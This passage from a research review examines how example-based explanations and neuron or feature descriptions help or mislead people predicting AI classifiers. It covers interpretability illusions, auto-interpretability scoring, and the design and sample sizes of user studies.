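Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, tested examples and saliency maps separately. Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that people recognise easily but networks confidently misclassify. The study had 160 participants in four equal groups, who predicted which of two labels a network had given to 89 photographs. The examples were sets of four, two for each label, again chosen by Bayesian teaching. The coefficients of the study's statistical model imply these rates of correct prediction for a typical participant:

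| Photographs | No explanation | Examples | Maps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 97% | 88% | 95% | 88% |
| Ordinary errors | 27% | 32% | 44% | 39% |
| Natural adversarial images | 26% | 35% | 49% | 47% |

Without explanations, people mostly expected the network to agree with them (belief projection). Examples weakened this tendency a little, and maps weakened it more. Folke and colleagues describe the benefit of maps on adversarial images as about four times that of examples, but it is roughly twice based on their coefficients.

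The examples also made people doubt correct labels. With ordinary photographs, the examples would raise overall fidelity only if the network was wrong on about two-thirds of the photographs, compared with about 14% for maps. People who already had maps did slightly worse when they also saw examples. No group saw random examples, so the study doesn't show whether the selection method caused these problems.

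### Information in the examples and benefit to people

Examples might help so little because they contain little useful information or because people don't use it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure the information in an explanation separately from its benefit to people. They define the information using an ideal reader who knows exactly how explanations of that kind relate to the truth. It is how much more accurate this reader could be using only the explanation than always making the same best guess. The benefit is how much accuracy improves when real people receive the explanation.

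They reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Some participants saw two similar reviews as examples. Others saw the review with words highlighted, either those that mattered most to the classifier or random ones.

The ratios Guo and colleagues report imply that the examples contained information worth about 20 to 25 percentage points of accuracy. People gained 8 points from the examples (95% confidence interval 4 to 11), 10 from the real highlights and 7 from the random ones.

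People therefore gained less than half of what an ideal reader could have. Random highlights shouldn't reveal whether a review is genuine, yet they helped almost as much as the examples, so some of the benefit may have come from something other than the content, perhaps from reading more carefully. The estimate of the information is also indirect, because Guo and colleagues had to recreate the explanations that participants saw, which were missing from the original data.

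They suggest first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what those people's judgements lack. For a teaching set, this would mean concentrating on inputs that people get wrong without explanations and the classifier gets right, or the reverse.

### How examples make a wrong label persuasive

Suppose a classifier labels a husky "wolf", and the explanation shows the three most similar photographs that it also labels "wolf". The mistake will look reasonable because the method picked photographs that resemble the husky. Bayesian teaching can have the same effect when its target is the classifier's label. Examples that help someone predict the label "wolf" also give them a reason to believe it, which is dangerous if they are deciding whether to accept the classifier's answer.

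In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, an experiment with 274 people, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) found signs that people relied more on wrong advice when the explanation contained examples, even though examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret. No style of explanation improved reliance compared with advice alone.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found examples more helpful. In two tasks, predicting incomes and classifying biographies, examples helped people stay accurate when the AI was wrong. Explanations that highlighted features made people rely on the AI more, whether or not it was right. The gain in accuracy from examples was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) but not quite for incomes (p = 0.07). Whether examples reveal or hide a classifier's errors may depend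 on which cases people see.

### Typical members instead of nearest neighbours

One remedy is to show typical members of the category that the classifier named. If the husky doesn't look like a typical wolf, the mismatch becomes visible. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* tested this idea on handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. The method works roughly as follows:

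1. For each digit, find the patches of the image that most often affect the network's label.
2. Keep the patches that matter across many images of the digit, and remove near-duplicates.
3. Build a reference image of the digit from the median brightness of each pixel.
4. Show the three training images that differ least from the reference image within those patches.

The last comparison does not use the image the learner is asking about, so that image affects the ranking only through its label. Compared with ordinary nearest neighbours, the selected images were farther from that image but closer to the reference image.

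In the user study, 98 English speakers rated on a five-point scale whether the network's labels for 36 digits were correct. Half of the labels were wrong. One group saw the nearest neighbours and the other the typical images:

| Measure | Nearest neighbours | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong labels | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of correct labels | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Labels judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
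| Seconds per digit | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The typical images made people more suspicious of wrong labels than nearest neighbours did, without making them doubt correct ones (p = 0.003 for the interaction). Trust in the system didn't differ significantly. The study had no group without examples, so the typical images may only have misled people less than nearest neighbours did. The participants also didn't know the script. The choice of examples might matter less when people can form their own opinion of a label, as they can with pictures of familiar animals.

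### Other ways to reduce over-reliance

Another option is to include cases that count against the classifier's label, such as a nearest unlike neighbour or a similar case that the classifier got wrong. The pneumothorax study included the classifier's false alarms and misses, but didn't test their effect separately. Such cases can also mislead people. Casolin and colleagues describe a bird identification experiment in which examples that disagreed with the AI's advice were especially deceptive. People may have decided whether to trust the advice simply by checking whether the examples agreed with it.

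It also helps if people can check an answer easily. Casolin and colleagues cite five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they are easier to understand, and that people use explanations more when they are rewarded for good performance. These findings favour a few examples with visible differences over a large set that takes a long time to compare.

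Showing too many errors can cause the opposite problem. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), 234 people tried to detect deceptive reviews with an AI's help, and some first did an exercise meant to reveal the AI's strengths and weaknesses. The exercise didn't improve their reliance on the AI. Those who saw its weaknesses early underestimated its performance and relied on it less. A teacher who wants to show errors should therefore probably begin with ordinary correct cases and say how often the classifier is right.

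## Choosing examples to describe a feature inside a neural network

Examples can also show what a single part of a network responds to. For each input, a neuron computes a number called its activation, and the inputs with high activations often have something in common. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the first network's activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of which are zero for any given input. Each position in this list is a feature, and features tend to be easier to describe than neurons.

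One can treat a neuron or feature as a category, like a classifier's, and the inputs that activate it more strongly as more typical members. To find out what a neuron or feature responds to, people usually look at the inputs that activate it most. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating a neuron's different meanings, still starts this way.

### Dogs or fur

Suppose a feature in an image network responds to fur. In a collection of 10,000 photographs, it activates on 1,000, all of which show fur:

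| Activation | Photographs | Dogs | Other furry things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| Below 4 | 700 | 102 | 598 |

"Fur" seems to describe this feature better than "dogs". The ten photographs with the highest activations would suggest "dogs" on their own, because they are all close-ups of long-haired dogs. But the middle row includes cats, a bear, a fur coat and a sheepskin rug, so the feature doesn't need a dog, or even an animal.

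The description "dogs" is too narrow, because it leaves out 70% of the photographs that activate the feature. Suppose 18 of the other 9,000 photographs show dogs without visible fur, such as hairless breeds and statues. Then the description is also too broad, because these photographs, called near misses, fit it but don't activate the feature. A selection of activating photographs can't include near misses, whatever activation levels it covers.

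A test of the description can easily miss both mistakes. If it uses the 50 photographs that activate the feature most strongly and 50 random ones that don't activate it, a person who relies on the description "dogs" will classify about 98% correctly. If the 50 activating photographs are instead chosen at random from all activation levels, the expected score drops to 65%. Even then, there is a 90% chance that the 50 inactive photographs include no dogs, so the test would probably not reveal that the description is too broad.

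### The same neuron in four collections of text

The top examples also depend on the collection they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, a Google language model. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels.

For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Each collection suggested a clear description that the others contradicted.

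To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, but in 4 of the 29 random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons in the layer. Both annotators found patterns in 27 of 33 sets of top sentences for these directions. A pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own. Sentences with similar content lie close together in BERT's embedding, so the top sentences in almost any direction tend to be neighbours with similar content. Each collection also occupies its own region of the embedding, so the neighbours change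 with the collection.

The activation values suggest that some "top" sentences didn't activate the neuron especially strongly. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of collections, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, even the top sentence from one collection activated the neuron less than any of the top ten from the other. Ranking the sentences from both collections together would have shown the difference.

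Some meanings did hold across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but it would almost never happen by chance.

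They recommend testing every description on several data sets. A mixed collection of text also helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used one, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

### Middle and weak activations

Examples from the middle of a feature's activation range can correct a description that is too narrow. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the generated images that activated one feature most strongly all contained a tennis ball. Images that activated it less strongly often had no clear ball but showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a court.

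Middle levels can also reveal a second meaning. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that different concepts can occupy partly separate ranges of one neuron's activation. A single description would then have to cover unrelated things. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) deals with this in three steps:

1. Take texts from several levels in the upper part of the activation range.
2. Group them by the similarity of their embeddings.
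3. Have a language model write a separate description for each group.

Weak activations are harder to interpret than strong ones. According to *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a feature's strongest examples commonly have a clear focus, while weaker ones are noisier. One feature responded strongly to text about the space shuttle, but less strongly to "shuttle" in a sentence unrelated to space and to "enterprise" in the name of an aircraft carrier. The weaker activations may be noise, or the feature may respond partly to the words themselves, whatever the topic.

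It is worth checking whether a feature that seems to respond to a topic is only responding to a word. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined a feature described as "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". The feature also activated strongly on the word "exposure" in texts about photography, so the description was wrong to name a topic.

### Real photographs and synthetic images

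A program can also create an example by adjusting the pixels of an image until the feature's activation is as high as possible. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared such synthetic images with real photographs. Ten people saw nine images that strongly activated one part of an image network and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were real photographs and 82% when they were synthetic.

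A second experiment with 23 people also varied how many images they saw:

| Images shown | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strongly activating and nine least activating | 91% | 72% |

Borowski and colleagues report that seeing more images tended to help, as did seeing both extremes. The rows above differ in both respects, so they don't show how much each contributed.

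Borowski and colleagues took the two photographs in each question from opposite ends of the activation range, because they wanted to measure the best performance people could achieve. Someone who mistook the fur feature for "dogs" would do well on these questions. The experiments also had no condition with examples from the middle of the range.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) gives both extremes to a model instead of a person. It shows the model images with high and low activations, along with edited versions, and asks what distinguishes the two groups. The test of the description is again to choose which of two images has the higher activation.

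### Descriptions written by a language model

A network can have millions of features, too many for people to describe. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 for the task. GPT-4 read a few excerpts in which a neuron in the older model GPT-2 was most active and wrote a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each word of some test excerpts. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

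OpenAI's summary of the project, *language models can explain neurons in language models*, says that GPT-4 wrote descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but that they were worse than descriptions written by people. The scores were low, and Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* gives an average of 0.147 for one layer, where perfect predictions would score 1.

Even the best descriptions were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the descriptions of the 0.6% of neurons with the highest scores. About a third of the activations predicted from these descriptions didn't occur (a precision of 0.64).

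Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, tested which examples the describing model should read. They gave it 40 short texts for each of more than 500 features, then scored every description on 100 activating texts from all levels and 100 random inactive ones. For the detection score, another model read the description and judged which texts would activate the feature. Fuzzing asked whether the right words in a text had been marked, and the embedding score ranked texts by their similarity to the description. The median scores were as follows, with about 0.5 expected by chance:

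| Texts shown to the describing model | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Random activating texts | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each tenth of the activating texts | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Paulo and colleagues conclude that sampling from the whole range significantly improves the scores. The first two scores did improve, but only by two to four points, and the embedding score was higher with the top examples. With random texts, the middle half of the features had detection scores from 0.62 to 0.84.

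The last two rows are nearly the same because each tenth contains the same number of texts. Taking four from each therefore gives roughly what a random draw of 40 would give. If most activations are weak, both methods show mostly weak examples. Taking equal numbers from each row of the fur table would always include some of the 50 strongest photographs, which a small random sample can easily miss.

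Results also differed greatly between features, which the averages don't show. One feature responded to "buffer" and related words. The model's description based on the top examples was the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things, and it scored 0.74 on detection. The description based on examples from the whole range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.93. Another feature responded to descriptions of food, often leftovers. The description based on the top examples scored 0.89, but the one based on the whole range was a vague statement about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

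Combining the methods is one way to avoid both failures. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the describing model up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) addresses vague wording by having the model write descriptions in a structured language. These descriptions were as accurate as ordinary sentences but shorter and more consistent.

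### How much the scores depend on the draw

The same feature can get a very different score when the examples change. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two language models while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score. Detection was the most stable of their four scores:

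| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Average scores hardly changed across the four collections; for Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. But the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. The type of autoencoder mattered less than these choices, so we may learn little about which of two autoencoders is better by comparing them on one draw.

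Averaging over several draws would help. If one draw has reliability r, the average of k draws has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reaching 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues consider good, would take 14 draws for Pythia and 40 for Apertus.

The descriptions stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot. The changes in score may therefore come more from the test examples than from the descriptions. The detection test also used only top-activating texts and random inactive ones, so it would probably have missed descriptions that were too narrow.

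Even a reliable score wouldn't show that a feature is meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random baselines were competitive with fully trained autoencoders on four common measures.

### Inputs that should activate the feature but don't

Most features that Paulo and colleagues studied are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so random inactive texts rarely resemble the active ones. If a feature responds to "bank" only in texts about rivers, the description "the word 'bank'" is too broad, but it will pass a test in which no inactive text contains the word. *SAEExplainer* (2026) makes its test even easier by asking a language model for inactive sentences unrelated to the description.

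Paulo and colleagues suggest using similar features to find harder cases. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this by adding up to 50 texts that activate a similar feature but not the one being described. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* looks for sentences that don't activate the feature but closely resemble ones that do, and reports that these expose wrong descriptions more effectively.

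Another approach is to write new texts that ought to activate the feature and run the network on them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight features that none of the new texts activated, even though the features' descriptions scored above 0.9. Three of the eight may have failed to activate because the relevant words came at the very start of the passage. The other five suggest that a description can fit a feature's known examples and still leave out a condition for activating it.

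Counterexamples can also improve a description. OpenAI reports that descriptions scored higher when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and then revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses counterexamples written by a language model to check whether supposed "reasoning" features respond to reasoning or only to words that often accompany it. For the fur feature, someone could test the description "dogs" with pictures of hairless dogs, then test "fur" with a picture of a shaggy woollen jumper.

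## Testing whether the examples taught anything

A program can score the description of a feature, but finding out what people learned from a teaching set requires testing people. Such tests are uncommon. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 128 (0.7%) tested an explanation on people. The true share is probably higher, because they searched only titles and abstracts and didn't include the phrase "user study". Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, had already found 220 user studies from 2012 to 2022. Still, only one in five papers involved users in a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences that Suh and colleagues cite.

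### A protocol for the test

To measure fidelity, researchers ask people to study the examples and then predict the classifier's labels for new cases. They call a model "simulatable" if people can predict its behaviour this way.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran such tests with four safeguards. They kept the test cases separate from the explained ones, and they compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained. They also used equal numbers of the model's errors and correct answers, and made participants answer every question. A test of a teaching set can follow the same principles:

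1. Set aside the test cases before choosing any examples, and remove near-duplicates of them from the candidate pool.
2. Run the classifier on the test cases and check their true labels by hand. Keep equal numbers of correct answers and errors.
3. Write down the main comparison and the result that would count as success.
4. Assign each participant at random to one group, or "arm", of the experiment.
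5. Give every arm the same instructions and the same time to study.
6. Ask "What will the classifier say?" about each test case, in random order, with no feedback and no option to skip.

For the third step, Yang, Folke and Shafto suggest basing the pass mark on the intended use, such as users catching 95% of the system's mistakes. The instructions in the fifth step should be identical because people draw narrower conclusions from examples they believe a teacher chose.

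Feedback during the test would teach people more about the classifier, so any practice with feedback belongs in the study phase. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), participants predicted 15 cases with feedback after every five, then another 15 without feedback.

The experimenter must also decide whether the examples stay on the screen during the test. Hase and Bansal's participants couldn't look back at their 16 examples, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. It makes sense to hide the examples if users will have to rely on memory, and to show them otherwise.

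### What each control arm isolates

To find out why people did well, the experiment needs at least three arms besides the one that studies the chosen set:

| Control arm | What participants study | What the comparison with the chosen set isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Only the instructions and category names | Whether the set taught anything |
| Random examples | The same number of random cases | Whether choosing the cases helped |
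| Prototypes only | The same number of prototypes | Whether the atypical and boundary cases helped |

Suppose the average scores are 60% with no examples, 66% with ten random examples, 67% with prototypes and 70% with the chosen set. The chosen set raised fidelity by ten points, but random examples raised it by six. Choosing the cases therefore added four points, three of which depended on including atypical and boundary cases.

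Every arm that shows examples should show the same number of cases. If the chosen set has six prototypes and four boundary cases, the prototype-only arm should have ten prototypes, or the comparison will also measure the effect of seeing more cases. Each participant in the random arm should get a separate random draw, because a single draw might be unusually good or bad.

Participants who see no examples also get less practice at looking closely, which weakens the comparison. In the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, highlighting random words helped people almost as much as showing examples. The no-examples group could study the same photographs without labels to get similar practice.

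If the examples come with captions or other explanations, the study should include another arm in which participants see the same examples without them. Hase and Bansal used this comparison in 39 tests taken by 32 undergraduates. One of their five methods explained each example by showing the most similar prototype and the features that mattered most to the match. On new cases, these explanations changed fidelity by −2.6 points, with a margin of error of 9.6 points.

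The same explanations did better in a second test, in which people saw an input and its label and predicted the label of an edited version. They raised fidelity by 9.5 points (p = 0.03). But this was the only significant result among ten comparisons, and the chance of getting at least one by luck in that many is about 40%.

### Why overall fidelity misleads

If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a learner who always answers with the truth will score 90% while knowing nothing about the classifier. Someone who has learned a good deal about its errors can score less:

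| Learner | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Ordinary mix | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the true label | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Has learned to expect some errors | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% |

The second learner predicts half of the classifier's errors but wrongly expects an error on a tenth of the cases that the classifier gets right. In the ordinary mix of cases, these false alarms outweigh the errors it predicts correctly. The reverse is true if the classifier is wrong on more than one case in six, or if errors matter more than correct answers, as they do for the radiologist. Reporting the scores for correct answers and errors separately lets readers calculate the overall result for any mix.

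In a balanced test with two possible labels, someone who recognises every case and always predicts that the classifier will be wrong will score 50%, the same as someone who always predicts that it will be right.

Published tests don't always have this balance. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used 20 test texts from each of two collections, chosen so that the models were right on 80% to 90% of them. With only two to four errors per collection, a careful reader could score 80% to 90% without any explanation, just by labelling the texts correctly. According to *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), a few studies score people against the true label instead of the model's, which measures how well people do the task themselves.

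### Splitting the results by type of case

Researchers should also split the results by whether a test case is typical, atypical or near the boundary. A simple rule is to count a case as near the boundary if its margin is below a fixed limit, then divide the rest into typical and atypical using a limit on local density. Researchers should set both limits before anyone takes the test. Splitting each of the three types by whether the classifier was right gives six groups of test cases.

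Comparing scores across the groups helps to explain an improvement. If boundary pairs work as intended, they should raise scores near the boundary without lowering them elsewhere. If scores rise only on cases the classifier gets right, people may just have learned to tell the two terriers apart.

Errors far from the boundary, where the classifier is confident, may be hard to find. In Booth and colleagues' digit data, real confident errors were so rare that finding six would require labelling about 2,500 images and checking every apparent error by hand.

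Edited inputs are a good way to test whether people know where the boundary is. Hase and Bansal arranged for half of the edits to change the model's label, so that people couldn't succeed by repeating the original one. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations made people less likely to repeat a language model's original answer, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers had constructed the edited questions.

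### How many people the test needs

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For a comparison between two arms, the number per arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where δ is the difference between the arms and σ is the standard deviation of scores between participants. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ if it exists. Assuming a standard deviation of 12 points, the formula gives:

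| Difference between arms | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 23 |
| 5 points | about 91 |
| 3 points | about 251 |

Assuming a standard deviation of 12 points is reasonable for a test with about 30 cases. The results of Vong and colleagues' experiment with children's faces imply a standard deviation of just under 10 points on 88 cases, and scores vary more on a shorter test because luck affects them more. Doubling the test from 30 to 60 cases would reduce the number of people needed per arm to detect a 5-point difference from 91 to about 67. Even with unlimited cases, the study would need about 45 people per arm, because people differ in ability.

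Splitting the results by type of test case requires still more participants. With five test cases in each of the six groups, the standard deviation within a group is about 22 points, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 311 people per arm. With 20 errors and 20 correct answers, detecting the same difference in either half takes about 112 people per arm. It therefore makes sense to choose the sample size for the split between errors and correct answers, and to treat differences between the smaller groups as hypotheses to test in another study.

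Many studies are too small for this. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* tested each kind of explanation on 20 people, enough to detect a difference of about 11 points under the same assumptions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study, and 21 of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. With 16 users split into two equal groups, a study could detect only differences of about 17 points or more. Peters and Carman report that 111 of 126 quantitative studies didn't mention this kind of calculation.

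Comparing chosen examples with random ones will probably need the most participants, because the difference may be only a few points. Four arms of 251 would need about 1,000. If that is too many, the arm with random examples is the one to keep.

### Faults in the test and how to spot them

A test can produce a high score or a large improvement for the wrong reason:

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| The test cases resemble the teaching cases | A program that copies the label of the nearest teaching case does as well as people, and people's scores drop on less similar cases |
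| The examples carry true labels instead of the classifier's | No example shows an error, and studying the set makes people worse at predicting errors |
| Someone tuned the examples on the test cases | The advantage over random examples disappears on cases drawn later |
| The study measured liking or trust instead of prediction | The main result is a rating |

The first fault is most extreme when people are tested on the same cases that were explained to them, as Hase and Bansal found in three earlier studies. Bayesian teaching for single photographs raises a related problem, because the program uses the label that people must predict to choose the examples. Such an experiment shows whether examples can convey a known label, but not whether people could predict the label of the next photograph without help.

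Asking people to rate an explanation is a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal's participants rated on a seven-point scale how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. For text, the chance of a correct prediction was between 2.9 points lower and 5.2 points higher when an explanation was rated 5 instead of 4, so the ratings may have carried no information about whether participants would predict correctly. An explanation that combined four methods was among the highest rated but didn't clearly improve fidelity. Suh and colleagues report that many of the studies they read only asked questions such as "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?"

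Even a sound test of whether people can predict a model's output may not show whether the examples serve their purpose. Guo and colleagues treat such predictions as a proxy and recommend measuring the decision that the explanation should improve. For the radiologist, this means also recording which scans she leaves to the classifier and how many diagnoses are correct as a result.

### Simulated learners as a first screen

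Testing a dozen teaching sets on people would be expensive, so one option is to narrow them down first with a simulated learner. This learner must be a different model from the one used to choose the examples, because a set selected to work well with that model will also do well when tested on it.

One alternative is to train a program on the information that people would receive, as in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. If the program can't predict the classifier's labels from a set of examples, the set may contain too little information. But unlike a person, the program doesn't already expect a barn to be labelled "barn". *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, concludes that such simulations can't yet replace people, partly because cognitive biases affect human decisions.

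*Beyond Proxy Metrics* gave 14 language models adapted versions of five human studies and compared how people and models ranked the explanations. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the study closest to teaching with examples, it was 0.71, and eight models reproduced the human order exactly, with counterfactuals first, causal explanations second and no explanation last. Only about two of the 14 would do so by chance. However, people averaged 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% in those three conditions. With a standard deviation of 12 points, confirming either gap would take at least about 400 people per group, so the human order may be uncertain.

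A language model doesn't have to match people's scores to rank two teaching sets correctly. Suppose people score 66% after random examples and 69% after chosen ones. A model that scores 15 points too high on both will still rank them correctly. If it scores 15 points too high after random examples but only 10 too high after chosen ones, it will get 81% and 79% and reverse the order. Small differences are therefore the easiest to get wrong. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* found that rankings were most reliable when the kinds of explanation were clearly different and the effects were large. Two sets of ten photographs are the same kind of explanation and may differ by only a few points. About 100 runs were usually enough to make a model's ranking stable, but a stable ranking can still differ from the human one, so more runs won't solve this.

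A language model may also predict a classifier's labels without using the examples. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the labels of text classifiers, on tests balanced so that the classifier was right on half the texts. Given only a description of the task and the category names, the models scored above 70% on several collections of text. Always giving the true label would have scored 50%, so the models must have predicted at least 40% of the classifiers' errors without any examples. Adding examples and explanations often left their predictions unchanged.

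Poché and colleagues also tried replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1", which stops the models from solving the task directly. The explanation that then scored highest only revealed which category each label stood for. A teaching set could score well for the same reason, since a few clear photographs of barns reveal that "Class_1" means barns. The models in these tests had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't use step-by-step reasoning. Larger models might make better use of the examples, but they would also be better at solving the task without them.

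Studies outside explainable AI also suggest caution about using language models to simulate participants. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) simulated twelve real studies of where people click first, and found that the models often gave misleading answers and that assigning them personas changed little. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found that it could not simulate them accurately because it showed signs of bias and lacked depth.

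It is safer to use language models to find faults in the test before people take it, much as *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them to revise experimental designs. If a model scores 90% without examples, the test is probably too easy to show what the examples teach. To check whether a model uses the examples at all, researchers can swap the examples' labels and see whether its predictions change.

To draw conclusions about people from simulated results, researchers need some human results for comparison. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes statistical methods that use human data to correct for differences between simulated and real participants. In a simple version, people and a language model would both take the test with a few of the teaching sets. If the advantage over random examples was, on average, four points larger for the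 model than for people, the researchers would subtract four points from the model's advantage on the other sets. They would also have to widen the margin of error, because the correction is estimated from only a few sets.
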